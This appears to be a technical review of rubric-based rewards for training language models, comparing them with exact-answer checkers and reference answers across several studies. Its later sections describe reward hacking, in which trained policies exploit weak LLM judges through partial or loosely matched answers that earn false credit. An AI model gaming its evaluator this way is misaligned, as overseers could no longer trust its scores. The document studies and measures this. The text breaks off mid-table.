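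Palandye and colleagues found a case where combining rubric credit with an exact-answer reward worked worse than using either alone, even though both carried useful information. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with written solutions. Their process reward is the share of a response's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. They then took weighted averages of this and the exact-answer reward.

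| Weight of process reward | Weight of exact answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

A program computes the process reward, so the result shows the effect of partial credit without judge errors. The reward isn't independent of the exact answer, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces that answer. Partial credit's ten-point advantage is large, but each figure comes from a single training run of a very small model.

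The mixture that gave the process reward a weight of 0.1 scored 4.5 points below exact answers alone. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two signals. Under GRPO, though, the process reward can have a large influence even at this weight, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If five responses are all wrong, four with a process score of 0.2 and one with 0.4, the mixed rewards are 0.02 four times and 0.04 once. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.008, the advantages are −0.5 four times and +2 once, the same as they would be with a weight of 1. When every response in a group has the same outcome, the process reward alone determines the advantages, however small its weight, while the exact answer dominates in groups with both right and wrong responses.

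By this arithmetic, the mixture should behave like the exact-answer reward on some prompts and like the process reward on others, so its accuracy should lie between the two. Its accuracy fell below both, which is hard to explain by a conflict between the rewards, since the policy trained only on the process reward did best. With 1,319 test problems, a gap of 4.5 points is somewhat larger than the choice of problems would usually produce, but it might have disappeared in a second training run. The finding is a reason to test a mixture before relying on it, but it is not yet evidence that small rubric weights do harm.

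The paper's measurements contradict its summary's further claim that the process-trained policy reasons better. On 45 selected questions, only 22% of that policy's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the exact-answer policy and 60% for the mixture with a process weight of 0.9. The process-trained policy's solutions were also the furthest from the reference length. Although its reward was based on the share of steps that matched the reference, that share was only 64%, compared with 77% for the exact-answer policy. With so few questions, these differences are rough, but they don't support the idea that rewarding steps led to sounder solutions.

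### Replacing the known answer with a judge

Sanders and colleagues tested a rubric without any exact-answer check in the reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,600 problems with known solutions, then trained copies of it with DAPO on 1,400 other mathematics problems, using one of three rewards: Amazon's Nova Lite judging whether a response was likely to be correct, Nova Lite judging with a list of typical errors, or the checker MathVerify. The error list came from 200 failed attempts by the fine-tuned model, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had compared with the correct solutions.

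| Training reward | Known answers used for the reward | Accuracy on 340 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 0 | 5.5% |
| Plain judge | 0 | 10.5% |
| Judge with error list | About 200 | 15.2% |
| MathVerify | 1,400 | 16.1% |

Training with the error-list judge achieved 92% of the gain from training with MathVerify, and training with the plain judge achieved 47%. Out of 340 problems, the error-list policy solved about 3 fewer than the MathVerify policy and 16 more than the plain-judge policy. The difference of 3 is too small to rank the two rewards, and the difference of 16 is just within the range that chance could produce.

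According to a caption in the paper, the rubric reward beat verifiable rewards in mathematics. This holds only for a version that reached 19.9% with an added penalty for very short responses. The MathVerify policy had no such penalty, so the comparison changes both the type of reward and the penalty, and MathVerify with the penalty might have done better still.

Training with the error list required about one seventh as many known answers as training with MathVerify. The saving is proportionally smaller if the 1,600 solutions for the initial fine-tuning are counted, which brings the totals to about 1,800 for the error list and 3,000 for MathVerify. The reported accuracies are also the best that each policy reached during training, measured every ten steps on the same 340 problems. Selecting the best result this way requires another 340 known answers. A developer without those answers would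 have to choose a stopping point by the judge's scores, which did not closely track accuracy in the plain-judge run.

The accuracies were probably low because responses were limited to about 5,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored only 15.5% under this limit, although it had solved three quarters of the problems in the same researchers' classification experiment. The small policies' responses became much shorter during training, so part of what they learned may have been to finish within the limit. Any reward that favours complete answers could teach them that.

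The experiments also covered software repair, but without a verifiable-reward policy for comparison, because running the test suites during training cost too much. The error-list policy repaired 2 of 80 problems, and the plain-judge policy repaired none.

DynamicRubric trains only on prompts without known answers. A second copy of the policy's base model, the rubric writer, reads all eight responses to a prompt and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for that group. Part of the rubric writer's training reward is the weighted average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that meet a criterion. This is highest when each criterion splits the group in half, so the rubric writer learns to avoid giving all the responses the same score. A criterion can still split the group in a trivial way or favour the worse responses, so the rubric writer also earns reward when its criteria reproduce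 the order of responses already ranked by quality.

After this training, the Qwen3-8B policy did better than the original model on MATH-500, science questions from MMLU-Pro and the coding benchmark CodeScope. Training on open-ended prompts has sometimes made models worse at such tasks, but this result shows that a rubric reward can leave mathematical ability intact or improve it. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on exact answers, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of training on exact answers a rubric reward provides.

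### Rubrics built from test results

A coding agent may take dozens of steps in a repository before anyone can run the tests on its final patch. Yao and colleagues tried to reward the agent earlier, after 40 steps, using a rubric for how it had worked so far, such as whether it had reproduced the fault or checked its edits. In preliminary runs, rubrics from a relatively weak model gave poor guidance, and the resulting policies could not match those trained on test results. The paper mentions this only in passing, but the result is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a weaker rubric writer did more damage than a weaker judge.

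They then used past test results to build better rubrics, but ran no tests during the training itself. For each training task, GPT-5.6 Sol compared earlier attempts that had passed the tests with ones that had failed, and wrote criteria that distinguished them. The researchers kept a revised rubric only if it ranked more pairs of attempts in the same order as the tests. They also fitted the weights of the criteria to the test results, which raised agreement on 3,410 held-out pairs from 66.4% to 72.9%.

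The researchers trained and tested Qwen 3.5 9B on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They made three different splits of its 500 tasks, each with 250 for training, 50 for choosing the best checkpoint and 200 for the final test.

| Training reward | Part of the attempt used for updates | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 44.5% |
| Test result | All steps | 49.7% |
| Test result | First 40 steps | 49.8% |
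| Rubric score after 40 steps | First 40 steps | 51.6% |

This comparison is better than most because the third row shows that updating only on the early steps made no difference by itself. The rubric policy's lead of 1.8 points must therefore come from the reward or from chance. The margins of error, about one point for each policy, cover variation between repeated attempts at the test tasks but not between training runs. The result is good evidence that the rubric reward was about as useful as the tests here, and weaker evidence that it was better.

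The rubric reward produced equal training results even though it often disagreed with the tests. During training, it ranked only 60.9% of 21,938 pairs of attempts in the same order as the test results, where chance would give 50%. One reason may be that the tests often gave no information about which attempts were better. In 34.3% of groups, every attempt passed or every attempt failed, so the researchers had to discard or replace the group. With the rubric, they discarded only 9.9% of groups, because the attempts differed in approach even when they would all have had the same test result.

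The researchers also tried to keep GRPO from enlarging tiny score gaps. The judge could declare a group of responses indistinguishable, the training code dropped groups with too small a spread in scores, and the advantage was the score minus the group's average, not divided by the standard deviation. These precautions are part of the method, so the result doesn't carry over to an ordinary rubric under ordinary GRPO.

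By step 384, the rubric run had used 52.7% fewer tokens than the run trained on test results. This figure includes the tokens used by the policy and the judge during training, but not the earlier attempts that the agent had to complete and that had to be tested before GPT-5.6 Sol could write the rubrics. The saving depends on already having such attempts or using the rubrics many times. The small number of tasks held the test-based policy back, and with more tasks it might have caught up. Its validation results stopped improving after 128 to 256 steps, and its training recipe was designed for 14,600 tasks, while this run had 250.

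### Gains that almost any reward could produce

For some Qwen models, similar gains from two rewards aren't good evidence that the rewards are similar, because even a useless reward can produce a gain. In the MATH-500 result mentioned earlier, which Shao and colleagues reported in 2025, random rewards provided 74% of the benefit of correct ones (21.4 points out of 29.1). A random reward gives right and wrong responses the same advantage on average, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it, and the training must have strengthened something the model could already do.

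The weak results with other model families and on AIME 2025 suggest that the effect depends on the model and the test problems. But all five studies with detailed results above train Qwen models. The only Llama model is in a repeat of the DynamicRubric experiments. Most of the benchmarks in these studies are also older than AIME 2025.

A policy trained on random rewards would show how much of a gain depends on the reward's content. On MATH-500, exact answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4. If a rubric reward had raised it by 25 points, it would have achieved 86% of the gain from exact answers when measured from the untrained model, but only 47% when measured from the random-reward policy (3.6 of 7.7 points). The main comparisons by Xie, Sanders, Palandye and Yao and their colleagues include no such policy, so only the more favorable percentage, measured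 from the untrained model, can be calculated.

This uncertainty matters most for the claim that a rubric is nearly as good as a checker. In Sanders and colleagues' experiment, the plain judge produced 47% of the gain that MathVerify did, a smaller share than random rewards produced on MATH-500. The models and problems differ, so a random reward might have done much worse in their set-up. But the length limit was tight and the policy only had to learn to finish, so a random reward could also have produced a good part of both judges' gains. DynamicRubric's results on mathematics and code are the most affected by this uncertainty, because they consist only of gains over the original model.

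A benefit that every reward provides should raise all the policies' scores, so it is a weaker explanation for differences between them. Xie and colleagues' step-level policy beat the exact-answer policy by 7.7 points at 8B and 4.0 at 32B on AIME 2025, the benchmark where memorized answers are least likely to help. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so these leads amount to about two problems at 8B and one at 32B. They suggest that the step-level rubric provided a real benefit beyond that of the exact-answer reward, at least for this family of models.

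Using a Qwen policy may also hide a rubric's faults. In the experiments with deliberately flipped rewards, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a lower error rate than Qwen2.5-7B withstood, so a judge that makes many mistakes could appear to match a checker on Qwen but fail on another model. Repeating the comparison with a Llama or OLMo policy, new problems and a random-reward run would test both possibilities.

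## What a reference answer adds to a rubric

Most of the rubric rewards that came close to exact-answer training, including those of Xie, Sanders and their colleagues, used known answers. A judge with the right answer in its prompt only has to compare the response with it, which is easier than working the answer out. Some of the agreement between rubrics and checkers may therefore come from the answer rather than the rubric. That part of the agreement would not carry over to tasks without known answers.

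### Where the answer can enter

Developers can use a known answer at four points, separately or together.

| Use of the known answer | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| As a criterion, such as "recommends about 150 mEq" | The judge doesn't have to know the answer, only to recognize it | The other criteria can outweigh this one |
| As material for the rubric writer | The writer doesn't base criteria on a wrong solution of its own | The criteria can demand details that the reference merely happens to contain |
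| As text shown to the judge | The judge can spot false statements that no criterion covers | The judge may reward resemblance to the text |
| As a filter on sample solutions | The writer doesn't learn from solutions with wrong answers | Unsound solutions with right answers pass the filter |

A rubric without any of this can leave the hardest part of the grading to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on four generic criteria, the same for every prompt. One requires correct information without factual errors. To apply it to the bicarbonate question, the judge would have to supply the right dose itself, whereas the criterion in the table states it. The policy trained on generic criteria did worse than those trained on criteria written for each prompt.

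A rubric written with access to a reference can still include criteria that the reference doesn't support. The reference for the boric acid question establishes only that ethanol is the better solvent, and the criterion for that fact carries 19% of the weight. The criteria on solubility constants and emulsifiers come from the question, which asks about both, and the content of the rest comes from the rubric writer's knowledge of chemistry. If the writer had misunderstood the role of polarity, the reference would not have exposed the mistake.

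### The HealthBench experiment

Gunjal and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of rubrics and references, using HealthBench, the medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. They set aside 1,000 of its prompts for testing (HealthBench-1k) and trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 of the others. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. All three rubric rewards used implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating.

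| Training signal | Where the reference enters | HealthBench-1k score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | As text to imitate | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | Nowhere | 23.9% |
| Rating against the reference | Judge | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | Nowhere | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric | Rubric writer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | Physicians wrote the criteria | 34.8% |

Compared with the plain rating, the reference alone adds 7.8 points and the rubric alone adds 8.1. Together they add 12.0, less than the sum of 15.9, so their benefits partly overlap. The reference adds 3.9 points when the judge already has a rubric, and switching from the reference to a rubric written from it adds 4.2. By this measure, a reference without a rubric achieves 65% of the combined gain. The split isn't exact, because the reference goes to the judge in one case and to the rubric writer in the other,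 and nobody trained a policy with the reference in both places.

The reference was more useful for grading than for imitation. Fine-tuning on expert answers led to a lower score than even training with the plain rating, so copying them can't explain the gains from the two rewards that used a reference.

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" the rating against the reference. The table doesn't support this, since the two scores are 32.0% and 31.7%. If we assume that scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of about 25 points, chance alone could produce differences of about 2 points between two policies tested on 1,000 prompts. Variation between training runs would add to that. The reference-based rubric's 4.2-point lead over the reference rating is large enough to take seriously, but the 1.1-point difference between the model's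 rubrics and the physicians' is not.

In another experiment, six models wrote rubrics without seeing a reference. Policies trained on GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2%, and those trained on the other five models' rubrics scored between 31.1% and 32.7%. The lowest score, from Qwen-32B's rubrics, is below the score for rating against the reference, which contradicts the claim about the weakest variant. Rubrics written by o3-mini led to a score of 32.4% without the reference and 35.9% with it. Using GPT-4o instead of o3-mini, still without a reference, raised the score by about half of that difference.

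Training with Qwen-7B's rubrics led to a score of 31.9%, hardly less than with o3-mini's. A 7-billion-parameter model can't have contributed much medical knowledge that the judge lacked, yet its rubrics raised the score by 8 points over the plain rating. Much of the benefit of a rubric without a reference must therefore come from dividing the grade into explicit points. HealthBench may favour this kind of training, because it also scores a response by counting the points it covers. But the physicians' criteria, which have the same form as the test's, gave no advantage over the model's. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final responses, so every policy except the fine-tuned one was trained on scores from the model that evaluated it.

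### Multiple-choice science questions

A test with exact answers avoids the problem of the shared examiner. Gunjal and colleagues trained other policies on their science questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they report that the best rubric policy beat the plain rating by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench, both in relative terms. If the plain rating's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was around 35%, a 7% relative gain is 2.5 percentage points, or about five questions. The rubric policy's lead over the rating against the reference was even smaller.

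The 95% confidence intervals come from ten test runs per policy, each with the answer options in a different order, so they measure how much that order affects the result. They don't cover variation between training runs or the choice of questions, which adds almost ±7 points of uncertainty to each policy's score at 35% accuracy. The evidence that rubrics add something to a reference is therefore weak on the measure closest to a verifiable reward.

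In *AMARIS* (2026), adding a reference answer to a plain rating also raised the result, by 1.0 point on GPQA-Diamond and 0.9 on HealthBench. The paper's rubric system scored another 2.0 points higher on both, so the reference provided about a third of the combined gain, compared with 65% in Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench table. The rubric system's largest lead over the rating with a reference, 3.9 points, was on WritingBench, where a reference is only one of many good answers. The system improves its rubrics by revising them during training, so the 2.0 points reflect the value of those revisions as well as that of the rubric format.

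### A test that favours the reference

Gunjal and colleagues also tested judges without training a policy. They took clinician-approved ideal answers to HealthBench prompts and used OpenAI's o3 to make each one worse, for example by removing a safety warning, inserting outdated advice or making the tone dismissive. After checking the edits by hand, they had 3,027 pairs. Judges of several sizes rated both answers in each pair from 1 to 10, and a judge was correct if it rated the original higher.

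Every judge did better with a rubric than without, and small judges gained the most. Rubrics written without a reference helped less than those written from one. But the original answer in each pair was apparently also the reference for the rubric. If the rubric writer turns a warning in that answer into a criterion and o3 then deletes the warning, the edited copy is almost certain to fail that criterion. The result shows that a rubric written from a reference helps a judge notice departures from that reference. These pairs can't show whether it also helps the judge choose between two independently written answers, as GRPO requires.

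The benefit for small judges is less consistent in training. Policies trained with Qwen-7B as the judge scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without, but with Qwen-14B the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics make the choice of judge less important, but scores across the four judges they tried vary almost as much with rubrics (a range of 2.9 points) as without (3.4).

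### A reference without a rubric

If most of a rubric's accuracy came from the reference, a judge could skip the criteria and compare each response with the reference. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained policies this way in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, using 773,000 school mathematics questions and 638,000 college examination questions from at least 48 subjects. The college questions were originally multiple choice, but the wrong options were removed. Only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the college questions had a single numerical answer that rules can check. The reference answers for mathematics averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in standard benchmarks.

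The judge reads the question, the reference and the last line of the response, and outputs 1 or 0. A softer version of the reward uses the probability the judge assigns to that output. Because the judge is not given the reasoning, this reward is an exact-answer reward with a more tolerant checker, and it still gives full credit to a right answer reached through unsound reasoning.

Model judges agree closely when they grade against a reference answer. Verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the college questions. This suggests that the reference removes much of the subjectivity from grading, even in subjects such as law and psychology, although both models could still be making the same mistakes.

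Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several such rewards and measured its accuracy on 9,000 mathematics questions.

| Reward | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.4% |
| Word overlap with the reference | 41.7% |
| Rule: the reference appears in the response | 57.2% |
| Qwen 7B compares with the reference | 58.8% |
| Qwen 72B compares with the reference | 62.7% |

The reward for word overlap left the policy slightly worse than before training. A reference evidently has to be used to judge correctness, because a policy rewarded for resembling it can learn its wording without its content. The size of the judge also mattered, even though the judge had the answer. However, Qwen2.5-72B also graded the test, so the policy in the last row had the same judge in training and testing. To get a judge that needs less compute, Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter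 model on 160,000 of the large model's verdicts.

Others have applied similar methods to more subjects. According to Gunjal and colleagues, General-Reasoner, trained on 200,000 questions in fields such as physics and finance, gained ten points on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. Med-RLVR gained eight points over supervised training on multiple-choice medical questions with a 3-billion-parameter model. Both gains show how much a reference answer alone can help when questions have definite answers, though neither is evidence about rubrics.

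In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) compare a rubric reward with a reward for matching a known answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro read web documents and wrote questions, each together with a reference answer and a rubric. This produced about 102,000 questions with an average of 10.9 criteria each. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on these rubrics and another on reformatted question-answer pairs, with a reward of 1 for matching the known answer and 0 otherwise.

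| Benchmark | Answer match | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 49.50 | 49.36 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.91 | 86.96 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 36.08 | 41.45 |
| WritingBench (writing) | 37.09 | 38.24 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 35.61 | 54.88 |

The rubric policy leads by 4.4 points on average across seven benchmarks, but nearly two thirds of that lead comes from IFEval. The two rewards tie on MMLU-Pro. The criteria add little to matching against the reference answer when a question has one right answer, and they help most when a good response has to meet several requirements at once.

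### Source passages that only the judge sees

A reference can be a source passage rather than an answer. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) uses passages from scientific and technical documents. GPT-OSS-120B generated questions, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria, from about 100,000 documents in a US Office of Scientific and Technical Information collection. During training, the policy received only the question, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the response, the rubric and up to 50,000 characters of the source.

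The judge sees the source document and the policy doesn't, so the judge can check claims that no criterion mentions, and the policy can't copy from the document. But the policy also can't know what the document contains, so it can only learn to produce answers that tend to satisfy such criteria. Although the rubric writer had instructions to make every question answerable without the document, a good answer based on other knowledge loses credit if a criterion still depends on a detail found only in the document.

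The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes this one of the few rubric experiments outside the Qwen family. Its score on unseen questions from the same collection rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for a copy fine-tuned on question-answer pairs. These scores come from the judge used in training, whose prompt lists the expected keywords for each criterion, so a policy could raise its score partly by using the right vocabulary.

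Four benchmarks with known answers give a more independent measure.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.53% | 85.44% |
| MATH | 50.06% | 52.88% |
| GPQA Main | 25.22% | 33.93% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.24% | 32.32% |

Bhattarai and colleagues emphasize the gains on the science questions, but these are hard to interpret. GPQA offers four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the original model did no better. Either it lacked the relevant knowledge or it often failed to give its answer in the expected format. If the format was the problem, almost any reward for orderly answers might have raised the score. The gain on GSM8K is about 12 of 1,319 problems and could be chance. The gain on MATH, about 140 of 5,000 problems, is less likely to be chance.

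Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only once, reported no confidence intervals and did not isolate the effect of each component. In particular, they didn't train a policy with the same rubrics but a judge that couldn't see the passage, so the experiment doesn't show how much the passage contributed, if at all.

### What a wrong reference does

A wrong reference does more harm through a rubric than through a checker. Suppose that the published answer to a problem is wrong and all eight responses are right. An exact-answer checker fails all eight, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. It would learn something false only if a response matched the wrong answer. A rubric built from the wrong solution also contains criteria for its intermediate steps. Some of the eight right responses will satisfy more of these criteria than others, and GRPO will reinforce those responses.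 Partial credit, which helps on hard problems, here trains the policy in a wrong direction. Adding more criteria derived from the reference doesn't average out the error, because they all share it.

An incomplete reference causes less obvious problems. Gunjal and colleagues told the rubric writer that the reference was ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, and to use it only as guidance. The writer then has to decide what is missing, and for those parts the rubric is no better than one written without a reference. If the writer instead follows the reference too closely, the rubric gives no credit for correct points that the reference omits.

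### Valid answers that differ from the reference

Even a flawless reference is usually only one of several good answers. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are right, but six use the reference's method and score 0.90, while two use another valid method and score 0.70 because they skip a step listed in the rubric. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the six each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two each get −1.73. An exact-answer reward would have given all eight the same score and left the policy unchanged. The rubric makes the alternative method less likely, and over many steps the policy may stop using it.

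Accuracy on a test with known answers wouldn't reveal this loss as long as the reference method works. The loss would show up on problems where only the discarded method works. Developers can limit it by writing criteria about results instead of methods, as Mang and colleagues told Gemini to do, or by telling the judge to accept equivalent steps, as MathArena does. Both remedies require the judge to recognize unfamiliar valid arguments, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary.

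When a task has very many acceptable outputs, a rubric for the ideal one may not be worth writing. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives the example of virtual try-on, where a model generates a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment. The rubric writer has no ideal picture to consult. A reward based on the errors a judge finds in each picture did better on every measure than prompt-specific rubrics in the style of Gunjal and colleagues. It also needed only 12 judge calls for a group of 12 pictures, instead of 24. A judge can see that a sleeve is missing without knowing what a perfect picture looks like. Faults in an argument or a diagnosis are harder to see, so this result may not extend to text.

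### Separating the rubric from the answer

None of these experiments shows how much of a rubric's agreement with a checker comes from the reference answer. The HealthBench comparison tests combinations of rubrics and references but has no checker. Su and colleagues use questions with definite answers but no rubrics. Mang and colleagues come closest, since their rubric reward did well although neither the rubric writer nor the scorer was given the known answer. But they dropped the problems that Gemini, which wrote the rubrics, got wrong. Gemini could therefore produce the right answer to every remaining problem, and could have built it into the criteria without being given it.

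A direct test would use problems that a program can check and train copies of one policy with five rewards:

- the exact-answer checker;
- a judge that sees the reference but no rubric;
- a judge with a rubric written from the reference;
- a judge with the same rubric minus every criterion that gives away the answer;
- a judge with a rubric written without the reference, including for problems that the writer can't solve.

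If training with the full rubric produces a policy no more accurate than training with the judge that has only the reference, the criteria add nothing to accuracy. If removing the criteria that reveal the answer lowers accuracy to the level of the rubric written without a reference, the full rubric's accuracy came from the answer. If accuracy stays high, the remaining criteria track correctness by themselves, and rubrics for tasks without answers are more likely to do so too. Grading the same fixed responses with all five rewards before any training would also show how often each reward scores a correct response above an incorrect one for the same problem.

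The choice of final test matters as much as the choice of rewards. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), a model with the rubric in its prompt teaches a copy without it. Reading the rubric before answering raised Qwen-2.5-7B's rubric score on medical questions from 33% to 78%, and the rubric helped the teacher more than a reference response did. A model given the criteria can address each of them, so a test that counts criteria will favour any method that conveys their content to the model.

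*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a better procedure for tasks without a checker. It changes only the reward between training runs, then has two judges from different model families rate the final answers from 1 to 10 against a known good answer. Neither judge is given the rubric, which guards against a policy that has merely learned the rubric. The procedure still favors rewards derived from that same good answer, so a fair comparison of rubrics with and without a reference would need a second, independently written good answer for the final test.

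## How rubric scores and true quality separate during training

A judge's error rate measured on fixed responses holds only at the start of training. The policy then produces more of whatever the judge wrongly credits, so a rare error can become common.

Suppose a judge's only errors are accepting some wrong responses. On easy problems, 38% of the policy's responses are right and 2% are wrong but accepted. On hard problems, 1% are right and 2% are wrong but accepted. The judge is therefore 98% accurate on both kinds of problem. If training multiplies all accepted responses equally until only those remain, the policy will be right 95% of the time on easy problems but only 33% on hard ones. The judge's accuracy on hard problems will also have fallen to 33%, although the judge hasn't changed. In practice the result could be worse, because a trick that fools the judge on one problem may work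 on many others, while the policy has to work out each right answer separately.

### A training judge and a panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this separation on medical and science questions that have no checker. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from a published collection. One judge supplied the training reward, and a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses at regular checkpoints. The panel used the same rubrics and formula as the training judge, so any gap between the two rewards comes from differences between the judges' verdicts.

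The researchers chose a weak and a strong training judge by comparing candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on 2,000 responses from the untrained policy.

| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | False credit | Missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
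| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding, so the error columns are shares of all verdicts, while the error rates a and b used earlier are shares of the wrong and right cases. The panel gave the untrained policy about 25% of the available credit in medicine and 30% in science. If the policy met about those shares of the criteria, the weak judge credited roughly one in seven unmet criteria in medicine and more than one in four in science.

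The panel is also fallible. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The strong training judge did about as well, scoring about 80, and the weak one scored about 75, only four to six points below the panel members. The panel members agree with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts, so part of the weak judge's larger gap from the panel may reflect a reading of the criteria that frontier models share and experts don't.

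### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ w n u / Σ w n

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts. w is a criterion's weight, n is 1 if the credit is new, and u is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%.

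With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When the weak-judge medical run was repeated with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, both started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, so using a larger policy did not prevent the increase.

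These rates can rise without any new exploitation. Responses vary between checkpoints even when the policy isn't improving, and doubtful verdicts probably flip most often, so new credits should contain more errors than credits in general. Once real progress slows, such flips make up more of the new credits and can push the rate up. The reward curves are better evidence that wrong credits accumulated. The weak judge's reward kept rising, but the panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. With the strong judge, the two rewards rose together.

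The exploitation rate may not be a lower bound, because some of the rejected credits may have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues call it a lower bound because a single panel member can prevent a rejection. This assumes that unanimous rejections are always correct, but they match the experts' labels only about as well as a single panel member's verdicts do.

HealthBench is an outside test that uses rubrics written by physicians and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The table shows the two medical policies' scores on 1,000 prompts.

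| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and then lost 1.5 points, about a fifth of its gain. (The paper gives a quarter, which doesn't match its own scores.) A loss that small could be chance in a single comparison, but all five later checkpoints were below the peak. The weak judge slowed the improvement and then reversed a little of it, while the scores it gave rose steadily. Each result comes from one training run.

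### How the judges were fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. The invented examples below apply these types to the bicarbonate question.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires a dose and a reason for it, and the response gives only the dose |
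| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning about overcorrection, and the response only advises giving the dose slowly |
| A loose match counts as an exact one | 29.4% | The criterion requires an interpretation of the base deficit, and the response discusses acidosis in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have caused more of the kinds of errors the judges already made, rather than new kinds.

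The judge's most common error, at 32.9%, was to check only one of two required conditions. The grading instructions had already told the judge to give no credit unless a response met every part of a criterion, so another reminder would probably not help. Splitting such criteria in two should help more, since the judge would then have to grade each condition separately.

### Knowing when to stop

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sample ten responses, and measure how probable those responses are with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

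Δ = average of (log p without rubric − log p with rubric)

where both terms are averages per token. Δ is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it.

Within each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not show when the panel's reward began to fall. In the weak-judge medical runs at three policy sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, a modest improvement over the 0.45% to 1.81% lost by stopping at the peak of the training reward. Δ also cannot detect faults in the rubric itself, because it compares the policy with responses written to satisfy that rubric.

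### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the original model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge answer the same 500 prompts. The panel compared each pair of answers using the rubric and also without it. Without the rubric, it rated several aspects of each answer and its overall quality from 1 to 7.

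On 432 prompts, both comparisons produced a majority winner. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 of them (86%). Without it, the same models preferred the original on 355 (82%). (The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%, which don't follow from these counts.) The average ratings without the rubric were:

| Aspect | Original model | Trained policy |
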